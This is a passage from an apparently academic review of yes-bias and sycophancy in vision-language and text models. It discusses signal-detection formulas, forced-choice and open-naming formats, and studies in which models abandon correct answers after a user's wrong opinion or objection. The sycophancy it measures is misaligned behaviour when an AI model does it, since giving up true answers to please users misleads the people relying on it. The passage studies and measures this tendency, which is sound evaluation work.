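The two models give the same answer when the user says the flag is Chad's. They also end with the same answer after the user objects, so a researcher has to record their answers before the objection too. They answer differently when the question is neutral and when the user expresses doubt. If the picture showed Chad's flag instead, both would answer "yes" to the neutral question, and the user's doubt would be the only one of the three single-message prompts to produce different answers.

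If the doubtful user asks "Am I right?" instead of "Is it?", "yes" means agreeing with the user, and the two models give the same answer again. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the user claims to have studied a video carefully, makes a false statement about it, and asks the model to agree or disagree. Either a habit of agreeing or deference to a confident user would cause the same mistake. People who saw the same prompts were right 89.6% of the time on one set of statements and 94.5% on another.

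Real models can have both tendencies. A simple way to combine them is to add up their effects on the log-odds of "yes":

log-odds = e + b + s × v

Here e is the evidence from the image that the name is right, b is the model's constant leaning towards "yes", and s is the strength of its sycophancy. The user's view, v, is +1 if the user thinks the name is right, −1 if they think it is wrong, and 0 if they give no view. Subtracting the log-odds when the user says "it isn't" from the log-odds when the user says "it is" cancels b and leaves 2s.

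In an invented model with b = 1 and s = 2, the log-odds for a wrong name with e = −2 are −1 without an opinion and +1 if the user believes the name, so the user's opinion turns a correct "no" into a wrong "yes". For a right name with e = +2, the log-odds are +3 without an opinion and +1 if the user doubts the name, so the answer stays "yes". The user's influence is equally strong in both cases, but the wrong opinion changes the answer only when it favours "yes".

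### Text models asked whether they agree

Braun tested five text models on nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish, using mostly legal texts. A neutral question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other versions proposed the first option and asked whether it was right, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it.

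In English, when the question became a plain yes/no question, all five models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second option before. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern. For the German task, the change ranged from a 24% fall to a 220% rise.

Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement. The counts for "Do you disagree…?" don't support this well. In that version "no" means accepting the first option, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the models had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Every model answered "no" less often than it had chosen the first option. GPT-4o, for example, had chosen the first option 2,129 times but answered "no" only 1,476 times.

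So the English results look more like a bias against the proposed option than a preference for the word "no". The neutral version always listed the same option first, which may also have made that option more attractive. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) makes the related objection that Braun's design runs in only one direction and so can't separate agreement from a preference for a word.

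The 16 text models in Bhatt and Ivanova's study also leaned in both directions, and changing the prompt sometimes reversed the leaning. On questions about the properties of things, the MPT models leaned slightly towards "yes" when they saw only the question, but towards "no" when the prompt added an instruction and two worked examples, one answered "yes" and one "no".

Neither explanation of human acquiescence, in its simplest form, fits these results. "Yes" could still be a default learned from text, but only if the default depends on how often "yes" follows a particular kind of question. VLMs, for example, could learn it from the mostly positive answers in their visual training data.

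Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction-tuned models had less yes-bias on average than their base versions, although the social explanation suggests that training a model as a helpful assistant should strengthen the bias. Training can, however, increase the effect of a user's stated preference. Parikh compared "Is Luna the better choice?", about a name for a cat, with "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" For OLMo 3.1 32B, stating the preference raised agreement by 19 points before preference training and by 42 points after it. The two studies used different models and questions, but a single tendency to please seems unlikely to explain both results.

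### Stated opinions in text models

Sycophancy also occurs when there is no "yes" to favour. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven text models multiple-choice questions and added that the user believed one of the wrong answers. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). The researchers picked the user's belief at random from three wrong options, so a model guessing blindly would have matched it 25% of the time, and a model that knew some of the answers would have matched it less often. The stated belief therefore accounts for at least roughly 39 percentage points of the average.

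Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, changing the rates by at most 4.4 points for any one model. Opinions that began with "I believe" had more influence than those that began with "They believe". Wang and colleagues also measured the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B at each layer. The model developed a strong preference for the correct answer in its middle-to-late layers when the prompt contained no opinion, but not in any layer when the prompt contained a wrong one.

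Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested the effect of both right and wrong user opinions on about 42,000 short-answer factual questions. Their sycophancy rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong after a wrong opinion. Their correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after a right opinion. All 14 models were most accurate with right opinions and least accurate with wrong ones.

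The most influential wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording lowered average accuracy from 57% to 28%. But a model that repeats X may just be taking the question literally and reporting the stated opinion. The next most influential wording, which attributed the answer to an expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points.

The evidence conflicts on whether confident users have more influence on a model's answers. Seo and colleagues found that users who said they were unsure had the least influence. In Parikh's study, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" got more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 of 106 models, by 27 points on average. Parikh's questions had no correct answers, and part of the gap may arise because models read "maybe" as asking whether Luna might be better, which they can affirm for any name.

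### Opinions added to MME's questions

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, added user opinions to the yes/no questions in 11 of MME's 14 subtasks. They left out celebrities, landmarks and artworks, so film posters are the only subtask in their test about particular people, places or works. The table shows two models' scores out of a maximum of 2,200. The user adds "but I'm really not sure" to each opinion, except in the rows with objections.

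| User's opinion | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,442 | 1,847 |
| "I think the answer is [right answer]" | 1,867 | 2,025 |
| "I don't think the answer is [wrong answer]" | 1,661 | 1,925 |
| "I don't think the answer is [right answer]" | 1,180 | 1,704 |
| "I think the answer is [wrong answer]" | 952 | 1,261 |
| Objection after a right answer | 979 | 1,659 |
| Objection after a wrong answer | 1,200 | 1,582 |

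A constant yes-bias can't explain these differences. MME is balanced, so the opinions favour "yes" and "no" equally often, and a model that always answered "yes" would score 550 in every row.

On a yes/no question, "I don't think the answer is yes" and "I think the answer is no" express the same view. Yet both models did much worse when the user named the wrong answer than when the user rejected the right one. Part of the drop in scores may therefore come from the models repeating whichever answer appears in the prompt. Repetition can't explain all of it, because scores also fell when the user rejected the right answer.

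Users' wrong opinions turned 13.0% of Qwen2-VL 7B's right answers and 19.3% of LLaVA-1.5 7B's into wrong ones. Right opinions corrected 34.4% and 41.7% of their wrong answers, respectively. Correction rates would be higher if the models have weaker evidence for their wrong answers than for their right ones, because the same influence would then reverse more of the wrong answers.

Pi and colleagues also report a flip rate, which counts any change from the answer a model gave before the user stated an opinion. It ranged from 10.8% to 19.5% for five open-weight models. But not every flip is sycophantic, because a model can also change its answer to one that contradicts the user. GPT-4o must have done this at times in a smaller test with four subtasks and a maximum score of 800. It scored 677 without an opinion, 714 when the user named the wrong answer, and 632 when the user named the right one.

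Flip rates rose when the images were less clear. For an 8B LLaVA-NeXT model, reducing the resolution to a sixteenth raised the rate from 18.6% to 22.3%. Replacing the images with written descriptions lowered Qwen2-VL 7B's flip rate from 8.7% to 2.1% in the smaller test. Pi and colleagues attribute this to models being less confident about images than about text. But the descriptions stated the answers (for example, that a boy was wearing a blue shirt), which made the questions much easier. In the formula above, easier questions mean a larger e for right answers and a smaller e for wrong ones, so the same s would flip fewer answers.

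Training a model to resist misleading users can also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. Ordinary fine-tuning for this purpose cut Qwen2-VL 7B's sycophancy rate from 13.0% to 0.6%, but its correction rate also fell, from 34.4% to 6.2%. Pi and colleagues preserved most of the correction rate by training the model to describe the image and assess the user's claim before answering, which resulted in a sycophancy rate of 3.5% and a correction rate of 28.9%.

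### Objections after an answer

A user's objection to the model's answer is harder to interpret than an opinion stated in the original question. If a user objects to "no", the only other answer is "yes", so a model that changes its answer whenever a user challenges it looks the same as one that adopts the user's view.

*PRISM-VLM* (2026) separates instability from sycophancy by challenging the model's answer twice before the user suggests a particular false answer in a third challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its answer through all three challenges on 8% of the items, and Gemma-3-4B on 1%. The models had already changed 69% and 86% of their answers, respectively, before the user suggested anything. On the remaining items, both models adopted the false answer more often than they resisted it. Both were therefore unstable as well as sycophantic, but someone who saw only the final scores would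 have attributed nearly all the changes to sycophancy.

### Hints and pressure in newer VLMs

In *PENDULUM*, Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) tested five VLMs on 2,003 questions about 751 images, many of them deliberately confusing, such as photographs of camouflaged animals. They asked each question without a hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong one. Most of their example questions have a number or a word as the answer, but in one yes/no example the user wrongly says that there is no watermelon on a plate, so the hint favours "no".

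They report changed answers as a share of all questions. Dividing instead by the number of answers that were initially right or wrong gives approximate rates that are easier to compare with those of Pi and colleagues.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Right answers lost after a wrong hint | Wrong answers corrected after a right hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 11% | 45% |
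| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 26% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52% | 25% | 29% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 48% | 48% | 46% |

GPT-5 accepted corrections almost as often as Janus-Pro 7B but gave up far fewer right answers. Janus-Pro 7B followed right and wrong hints about equally often, which suggests that it made little use of the image to judge them. Qwen-VL-Max also followed both kinds of hint on puzzle pictures, where it was right 43% of the time without a hint, 100% with a right hint and 3% with a wrong one.

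Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five newer models that reason before they answer. They kept only the questions that a model had first answered correctly, then asserted a wrong answer in five ways. When the assertion was in the same message as the question, the models adopted the wrong answer between 17% (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) and 60% (Mistral Small 4) of the time.

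The plain statement "The answer is X" was the most effective, at 58% on average. An appeal to the user's own expertise reached 45%, "I believe the correct answer is X" 30%, and "I am absolutely convinced the answer is X" 24%. When Islam and colleagues tried other wordings, the plain statement kept its advantage on average, but the difference between belief and conviction did not hold up. A wish to please the user doesn't easily explain the plain statement's advantage, since it doesn't mention the user. The models may instead have treated it as information supplied with the question, like an answer key.

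Placing the assertion after the model's first answer reduced how often Grok 4.2 adopted the wrong answer, from 37% to 11%, but increased how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, from 40% to 51%.

Of the four sets of questions in the study, the set about pathology images produced the most sycophancy, and it was the only one made up entirely of yes/no questions. Islam and colleagues judged that the user's claim had corrupted the models' reasoning in 63% of these cases when the claim came with the question, and in 70% when it came later. For questions about social stereotypes, the figures were 14% and 10%. The yes/no format may not be the cause of this difference, because the pathology images may have been harder to read.

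The user always asserted the wrong answer, which was sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". The published rates combine the two cases. If a yes-bias contributed, the models should have agreed with the user more often when the user asserted "yes", like the invented model with b = 1 and s = 2. Pi and colleagues' data would allow the same comparison.

### Answers marked in the image

A form with an answer already ticked falls between yes-bias and sycophancy, because no user states a view but the tick may suggest one. Lim and Lee (2024), in *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*, turned multiple-choice questions into images and marked one option by filling in its bubble and colouring its text.

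On factual questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose an option 30 to 45 points more often when that option was marked. The increase was 11 to 24 points for GPT-4o mini and 4 to 21 points for Claude Haiku. LLaVA-1.5 13B's rate changed by less than two points in either direction. In Chan and colleagues' tests, the same model answered "yes" to 74% of Winoground's questions, so it can have a yes-bias without following marked answers, although it may simply not have detected the marks.

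The effect depended heavily on the page design. On questions about social situations, Claude Haiku chose an option 6 to 15 points more often when it had a light blue highlight, and 42 to 65 points more often when it had a filled-in bubble and yellow highlighting.

When Lim and Lee doubled the size of one option's text without marking it, GPT-4o mini also became more likely to choose that option. At least part of the effect probably comes from making an option stand out, since large print isn't an opinion. The name in "Is this the flag of Chad?" also stands out, because it is the only country in the prompt.

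### When the question itself is a suggestion

A yes-bias is distinct from sycophancy only if the neutral question really is neutral, and arguably it isn't. Somebody who asks whether a flag is Chad's probably suspects that it is, and a model could pick up on this, which would make a yes-bias a weak form of sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy was much higher when the user didn't phrase the prompt as a question, and higher still in the first person. These results are consistent with a question having a small amount of the same influence, but also with it having none.

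Parikh's results count against the idea, at least for text models. Parikh asked 106 models whether Luna was the better name for a cat and, separately, whether Willow was, then did the same for 19 similar pairs of options. Only one option can be better, so a model that always picked one would answer "yes" half the time. The models answered "yes" 48% of the time on average, ranging from 1% to 91%, so naming an option didn't push them towards "yes" on average. Saying "I've settled on Luna", however, raised agreement in all but one model, by an average of 24 points. Some "no" answers were refusals to choose, which could hide a small push towards "yes".

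Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average, although it should make the suggestion stronger. In some older models it raised agreement, but much of that increase was a yes-bias that would have looked like sycophancy if Parikh had tested only "yes" and "no" answers. Replacing those words with the letters A and B cut the increase from 32 points to 4 for MythoMax and from 24 to 6 for Phi-4.

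One test of this idea in VLMs would change only where the name comes from. In one version the user would propose Chad, and in the other the prompt would state that a computer program had drawn Chad at random from a list. Both versions should state that half of the proposed names are right, because otherwise a model could reasonably trust a person's guess more than a random one. If the false-alarm rate were lower for the program's names, the user's apparent suspicion would be part of the cause of the bias. If the rate stayed the same, the bias would have to come from something else, such as a preference for the word "yes" or a willingness to accept any name on weak evidence.

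Another test is to train a model to resist users' wrong opinions. If yes-bias is weak sycophancy, this training should also lower the model's false-alarm rate on neutral questions, and by more than it lowers the hit rate. Pi and colleagues' fine-tuned models would suit this test, but the published scores on neutral questions don't separate false alarms from misses.

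## Forced choice, open naming and description instead of yes/no

Forced choice, open naming and asking for a description, such as "What colours are on this flag?", all avoid the yes-bias, but each introduces its own errors.

### Why a constant preference cancels

When the user gives no opinion, the log-odds of "yes" are the evidence e plus the constant leaning b. For two names and the same picture, the difference is

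(e₁ + b) − (e₂ + b) = e₁ − e₂

Comparing two names removes the model's leaning toward yes, however strong it is. Researchers can ask a separate yes/no question about each name and take the name with the higher log-odds. Tahmasebi and colleagues ranked names for news photographs in much the same way. Researchers can also put both names in one question and ask the model to choose.

Signal detection theory predicts how often the model will pick correctly. The evidence for the right name varies around d'/2 and the evidence for the wrong name around −d'/2, both with a spread of 1. The model is correct when the right name has more evidence. If the two amounts vary independently, their difference has a mean of d' and a spread of √2, so

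proportion correct = Φ(d' / √2)

For the invented Model A, with its d' of 1.39, this gives about 84%, compared with 67.5% on its yes/no questions. Only half of that improvement comes from removing the leaning, since without it Model A would get about 76% on yes/no questions, as Model B does. The other eight points come from the choice between two names, which gives the model two pieces of evidence instead of one. With four names, the same d' gives only about 67%, so percentages from different formats shouldn't be compared directly.

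The formula assumes normal distributions of equal width, the same bias for every name, and no preference for the name that comes first. It also assumes that a name produces the same evidence whether it appears alone or beside another.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because the model compares both names with the same picture. A sharp, typical photograph of a flag may raise the evidence for every country, and a blurred one may lower it. That shared part cancels, as b does. If the two amounts of evidence have a correlation of r, the formula becomes Φ(d' / √(2(1 − r))), and with r = 0.5 Model A would be right 92% of the time. A d' calculated from forced choice with the simpler formula can therefore be higher than one from yes/no questions, even though the model is no better at recognising flags.

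### Two names or two pictures

A forced choice can also offer two pictures and one name, as in "Which of these is the flag of Chad?" This controls for how familiar the name is, but the model may still prefer one of the pictures, such as a clear, centred flag over a crumpled one on a pole. Offering two names for one picture instead controls for anything about the picture that makes every name seem likely. It doesn't remove a preference for one of the names, so a model whose training data mentions "France" far more often than "Chad" may favour France whatever the flag.

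Asking both kinds of question about the same pair of flags would show which preference a model has. If it picks "France" for both flags when choosing between names, and picks the right flag for each country when choosing between pictures, it can tell the flags apart but favours the name "France".

### Preferences for a letter or a position

Multiple-choice questions usually label their options with letters, and a model may favour a particular letter or position in the list. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas, 2025) tested this with photographs of birds, dogs, other species, aircraft, cars and food. The model had to pick the description that matched the photograph. The wrong descriptions were of unrelated things such as vehicles, moderately different members of the same group, or the most similar members. The researchers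 also reversed the list so that it ran from D to A.

The table shows accuracy on birds when the descriptions included the species' names. The figures in brackets are for the reversed list, and blind guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Unrelated options | Other birds | Most similar birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 100% (99.9%) | 99.9% (99.7%) | 76.7% (72.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 100% (93.4%) | 99.7% (84.9%) | 69.6% (48.0%) |
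| InternVL2.5 8B | 100% (100%) | 100% (99.5%) | 60.5% (66.0%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 99.7% (86.4%) | 62.7% (51.5%) | 28.3% (33.7%) |

Reversing the list lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 22 points on similar birds, and from 98% to 43% on moderately different aircraft. Some of this drop may come from confusion over the unusual lettering, since few lists start with D. InternVL2.5 8B and LLaVA-1.5 13B did better on similar birds with the reversed list, so the direction of the effect varies between models.

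The preferences grew stronger as the options became more alike. When the options described similar birds without naming them, LLaVA-1.5 13B chose "A" nearly three times as often as "A" was right, and it did so wherever "A" stood in the list, which points to a preference for the letter rather than the position. Qwen2.5-VL 3B showed a mix of letter and position preferences, favouring "C" in the normal list and "D" when "D" came first. Replacing the letters with numbers didn't help, and LLaVA-1.5 13B then favoured "1".

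Forced choice can replace a preference for "yes" with a preference for "A", and is likely to do so on the hardest questions, where yes/no answers are also least reliable. But researchers can cancel a preference for a slot by asking in both orders and averaging the results. If a is the model's preference for the first slot, the log-odds of choosing the right name are e₁ − e₂ + a when that name comes first and e₁ − e₂ − a when it comes second, which average to e₁ − e₂.

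Randomising the order without averaging is weaker. Suppose Model A favours the first slot by one unit on the scale of d'. It would then be right 95% of the time when the correct name comes first and 61% when it comes second. Random order prevents this bias from favouring either name overall, but accuracy is still 78% instead of 84%.

With more options, the usual method is to rotate the list so that each option occupies each slot once. *GYROval* (2026), which concerns text models, notes that four options need four runs this way, while trying every order would need 24. It also reports that neither telling a model that the order is random nor asking it to reason step by step removes the position bias.

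Rotation also shows how many answers depend on the order of the options. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small text models, when every option appears equally often in every slot, the unevenness in how often a model picks each letter equals the share of questions whose answer changes with the order, multiplied by how strongly those unstable answers favour particular letters. A model that changes 10% of its answers, always towards "A", can therefore look as biased overall as one that changes 40% with a much weaker preference, even though the second model's answers are far less dependable.

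### Elimination and "none of these"

A model that has never learned Chad's flag can still pick it from a list by elimination if the other options are Mali, Belgium and Ireland and it knows their flags. In the table above, elimination let LLaVA-1.5 13B choose correctly 99.7% of the time when the other options were things like vehicles and food, since it only had to recognize that the picture showed a bird. It did hardly better than guessing when the other options were similar birds.

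*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) found a similar effect with faces. LLaVA-OneVision estimated people's ages correctly 88% of the time when the wrong age ranges were random and 53% when they were close to the right one. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), InternVL3 scored 99.8% on multiple-choice questions about an animal's class, such as birds or insects, 90.8% when choosing between genera, and 61.2% when choosing between species of the same genus. A forced-choice score for "recognising birds" could therefore vary widely depending on how similar the answer options are.

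Forced choice also fails when every name offered is wrong. If someone asks whether a photo of the Forbidden City shows Mukden Palace, the correct answer is "no", but a model choosing between Mukden Palace and the Summer Palace can't give it. Adding "none of these" allows a correct answer, but the model then has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept the best name, a decision forced choice was meant to remove. A model could be as reluctant to choose "none of these" as it is to say "no".

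A longer list also makes it more likely that at least one wrong name will pass the model's threshold. The invented Model B accepts 25% of wrong names when given them one at a time. Suppose it is given three wrong names together and chooses "none of these" only if none passes its usual threshold. If the evidence for each name is independent, at least one will pass 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), so a model with no bias toward either answer on yes/no questions would name a wrong country in most of these cases.

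To measure how readily a model rejects a whole list of names, a test has to leave the right name out of some questions and report how often the model still picks one. The tests by Atabuzzaman et al., Narayan et al. and Yu et al. always include the right answer, so their scores don't measure this.

### The same names in different formats

Yu and colleagues asked true/false and multiple-choice questions about the same collections of aircraft and dog photographs. In the true/false questions, they proposed an aircraft model or a dog breed.

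| Model | Aircraft, true/false | Aircraft, multiple choice | Dogs, true/false | Dogs, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 77.6% | 58.8% | 77.5% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.6% | 94.8% | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 81.4% | 92.3% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| InternVL3 | 86.9% | 85.5% | 92.5% | 92.0% |

Neither format is easier for every model. LLaVA-1.5 7B lost 19 points on aircraft when it had to choose from a list, while Qwen3-VL gained 11. If Qwen3-VL had no bias toward either answer, its 81.4% on true/false questions would mean a d' of about 1.8, from which the formulas predict 90% with two options and less with more. It did better than that, so it may have had a bias on the true/false questions that the list removed. The listed options may also have been easier to reject than the names in the true/false questions. Under the same assumption, the formulas predict 86% with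 two options and 71% with four for LLaVA-1.5 7B, which scored well below that. It may have preferred certain option letters, as the 13B version did. Hit rates and false-alarm rates for the true/false questions would help to settle this, but Yu and colleagues report only accuracy.

The gap between formats was much larger when the prompt contained a misleading hint, such as a remark that the bird "seems to be" a black-footed albatross. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on bird species fell from 71.5% to 28.7% on true/false questions and from 74.0% to 63.0% on multiple choice. InternVL3's fell by 21 points on true/false and 9 on multiple choice. A user's opinion favours one name, so unlike a constant bias towards yes, it doesn't cancel out when the model compares two names. Yu and colleagues suggest that a list still helps because the model can rely on the right answer being listed and compare the options.

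Open questions are much harder. *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used photographs from six collections, including the same aircraft and dogs. GPT-4o was almost perfect on multiple-choice questions but scored between 60 and 75 out of 100 on open ones. On open questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 16 for aircraft and 20 for dogs. In Yu and colleagues' study, the same model scored roughly 78% on true/false questions about aircraft and 59% on multiple-choice ones. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so only the rough size of the drop is informative, but it matches the drop Rayeed and colleagues found for animals and plants.

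*Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled comparison, points the other way. It took open questions about everyday scenes that a model had answered correctly and used GPT-5.1 to rewrite each one as a yes/no and a multiple-choice question. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V then got at least one of the rewritten versions wrong more than 15% of the time. The design can only find losses, since it leaves out questions that a model gets wrong in open form but right in the others. The answers were also mostly ordinary words. A model that can see a chair can easily produce the word "chair", but it may recognise the name "Mukden Palace" without being able to produce it.

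Fan and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The relevant part of the image received 19% of the attention with open questions, 12% with yes/no questions and 13% with multiple choice. Restoring attention to that part raised accuracy by about 1.3 points on the everyday scenes and by 2 to 3 points on a harder set with small details. Reduced attention seems to explain only a small part of the errors, and switching from yes/no to multiple choice would do little to restore it.

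Even a well-designed forced-choice question may not draw out everything the image encoder has extracted. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports, for example, that Molmo averaged 68.4% on multiple-choice questions about species and similar categories, while its image encoder, CLIP, scored 86.7% when used alone to match pictures with names.

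### Scoring open answers

With open naming, someone has to decide which answers count as correct. Some answers are alternative names, such as "G-IV" for the Gulfstream IV. Others are true but less specific than the question requires, such as "Boeing 737" for a Boeing 737-600 or "albatross" for a black-footed albatross.

Yu and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the expected name. This method is simple and repeatable, but for an image of a Chihuahua it would mark the correct scientific name wrong and "either a Chihuahua or a pug" right. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4o list the acceptable names and had a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, give each answer zero, one or two points. For a Boeing 737-600, "Boeing 737" earns one point and "Boeing 737-200" earns none, because the 737-200 is a different aircraft.

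Such a scale is sensible, but a score of 64 doesn't mean that the model named 64% of the aircraft. Pang and colleagues also ask for a fact, such as a bird's diet, and their final measure combines recognition with factual accuracy. A model can give the right diet for flycatchers in general without identifying which flycatcher is in the image. On 300 answers, the scores from human annotators and from GPT-4o differed by less than 1%, so the choice of grader seems to matter less than the choice of scale. Narayan and colleagues avoided open questions because scores can vary between runs when another model matches the answers.

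If a model confirms "Mukden Palace" but can't name the building unprompted, the "yes" may have been a guess, or the model may have recognised a name it couldn't recall. A forced choice between Mukden Palace and similar palaces would distinguish these two possibilities better than open naming.

### Reversed wording

Reversed wording can expose a preference for the word "yes", because a model that accepts both "Chad" and "a country other than Chad" for the same flag has contradicted itself. But the model may instead have misunderstood the reversal. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) turned questions such as "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?", with two possible answers each. The accuracy of 20 VLMs fell by 29.7 points on average. The best of them, Qwen2-VL 72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people scored 89% on a sample of the negated questions. A preference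 for "yes" can't explain these drops, since the options were answers such as authors' names. In some model families, medium-sized models did worse than small ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that overlooks the "not" answers the original question, so the better it is at that question, the more often it gets the negated one wrong.

A model that overlooks the reversal gives the same answer to both questions, and so does one biased towards "yes". Telling them apart requires testing both right and wrong names. Shown Chad's flag, the first model answers "yes" twice about Chad and "no" twice about Mali, while the second answers "yes" all four times. Counting contradictions without separating right names from wrong ones mixes the two problems.

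### Describing first and deciding without the image

In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) combined reversed wording with open descriptions to find out where such errors arise. They asked eight open-weight VLMs (7 to 9 billion parameters) 670 questions about whether two things in a photograph, such as a white frisbee and a red dress, had the same colour or material.

Researchers first asked the model about each thing separately, for instance "What is the color of the frisbee?", then counted the two answers as "same" if the words were identical and "different" otherwise. In 66.3% of the 1,679 cases where a model had answered the original question wrongly, comparing its own descriptions this way gave the right answer.

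Five of the eight models leaned towards answering "different" and three towards "same". Qwen3.5 was right about 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that matched, while InternVL3.5 was right about 51.8% of the differing pairs and 76.2% of the matching ones. Three quarters of the pairs differed, so Qwen3.5's lean towards "different" helped its accuracy, which was the highest of the eight.

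Wu and Latecki then asked about each pair twice, once with "same" and once with "different". The two answers contradicted each other 31.4% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely. The table shows the contradictions on the 670 questions and the accuracy on a larger set of 957, before and after applying their proposed method.

| Model | Contradictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 91.6% → 1.0% | 55.9% → 77.4% |
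| Qwen2-VL 7B | 39.4% → 0.9% | 75.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.2% → 15.2% | 82.2% → 84.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 24.0% → 3.0% | 76.0% → 82.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.7% → 0.6% | 79.4% → 85.0% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 22.4% → 0.6% | 73.5% → 84.3% |
| InternVL3 8B | 23.7% → 4.8% | 74.7% → 82.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 23.1% → 0.9% | 61.8% → 81.4% |
| Mean | 31.4% → 3.4% | 72.4% → 83.2% |

LLaVA-1.5 gave the same word to both wordings nearly every time, and the mean without it is 22.8%. Qwen3.5 had the strongest leaning of any model but hardly ever contradicted itself, so it must have favoured the judgment "different" rather than the word "yes" or "no". Wu and Latecki treat both patterns as one answer bias, but only a preference for a word produces contradictions.

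When Wu and Latecki cropped and enlarged both objects to show them more clearly, the models' mean accuracy rose only from 68.2% to 69.3% on the 600 questions where this was possible. Comparing the models' descriptions of the original photograph gave an accuracy of 83.8%.

The next experiment gave the models' descriptions back to them. Excluding LLaVA-1.5, which couldn't reliably compare two written values, the models were right 73.2% of the time when they answered directly, 79.9% with the descriptions and the photograph, and 88.1% with the descriptions alone. Replacing the photograph with a plain grey image gave 86.3%, so most of the drop from 88.1% to 79.9% came from the photograph's content. With the photograph present, the models followed their descriptions 92.2% of the time when these agreed with the direct answer and 78.7% when they didn't.

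The resulting method has three steps. First, the model describes each thing while seeing the image but not the original question. Then a rule or the model itself decides from the descriptions, without the image. Finally, the method averages that result with the direct answer at equal weight. If a description is missing, it uses only the direct answer. All eight models improved, and their mean accuracy of 83.2% slightly exceeded the 82.8% of Qwen2.5-VL 32B answering directly. Asking a model to describe the objects and then answer in the same reply, with the image still in view, gained only 0.1 points.

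Mean accuracy rose from 58.0% to 71.0% on matching pairs and from 72.2% to 88.6% on differing ones, so the improvement didn't come from more frequent "different" answers. Accuracy is still lower on matching pairs, probably in part because the rule counts "beige" and "cream" as different colours. The method also depends on getting a description. Qwen2.5-VL, whose output was "cannot tell" for 46% of the objects, gained the least.

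### A version for names

Wu and Latecki did not test named entities, and their method doesn't transfer directly. The question "Is this the flag of Chad?" refers to only one thing in the picture, which the model has to compare with what it has learned about how Chad's flag looks.

In an identity version, one could ask the model for the colours and layout of the flag in the picture without mentioning a country, then ask it in a separate conversation, without the picture, what Chad's flag looks like, and compare the two descriptions. For a picture of Mali's flag, "green, yellow, red" would not match "blue, yellow, red", so the answer would be "no". If the model made this comparison itself, asking it to choose among several countries would be safer than asking whether the description fits Chad, because a model can also favour one answer to a text-only yes/no question.

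The descriptions would have to be precise enough to separate the candidates. "Blue, yellow, red" fits the flags of both Romania and Chad, and "a large palace with curved roofs" fits both Mukden Palace and the Forbidden City. For two photographs of zebras, the descriptions would probably both mention black and white stripes, and the rule would classify every pair as the same animal. Differences in wording push the rule towards "different" for colours, but a lack of detail would push it towards "same" for individual animals or similar buildings.

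A simpler version would ask the model to name the entity and then check whether its answer matches the proposed name. This method would rarely accept a wrong name, but it would accept a right one only if the model had come up with it unaided. Rayeed and colleagues found 3.9% accuracy for open naming. At that rate, the method would reject about 96% of right names, which is an extreme bias towards "no".

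## Calibration, decoding and training to correct the bias

A researcher can also keep the yes/no question and correct the answer. A model normally answers "yes" when the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are above zero, but any other number t can take the place of zero:

answer "yes" if log-odds > t

Suppose a model answers "yes" when its log-odds of "yes" are above a threshold t. Raising t by 1 has the same effect as subtracting 1 from the log-odds on every question. The questions stay in the same order when ranked by log-odds, so moving t can't make the model better at telling right names from wrong ones.

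Moving the invented Model A's criterion c from −0.95 to 0 raises its accuracy from 67.5% to about 76% and leaves its d' at 1.39. If Model A's log-odds have the same scale as an ideal observer's, the new threshold t is 0.95 × 1.39, or 1.32, so an answer counts as "yes" only when "yes" has at least 79% of the probability. Real models' log-odds often have a different scale, so t has to be estimated from data.

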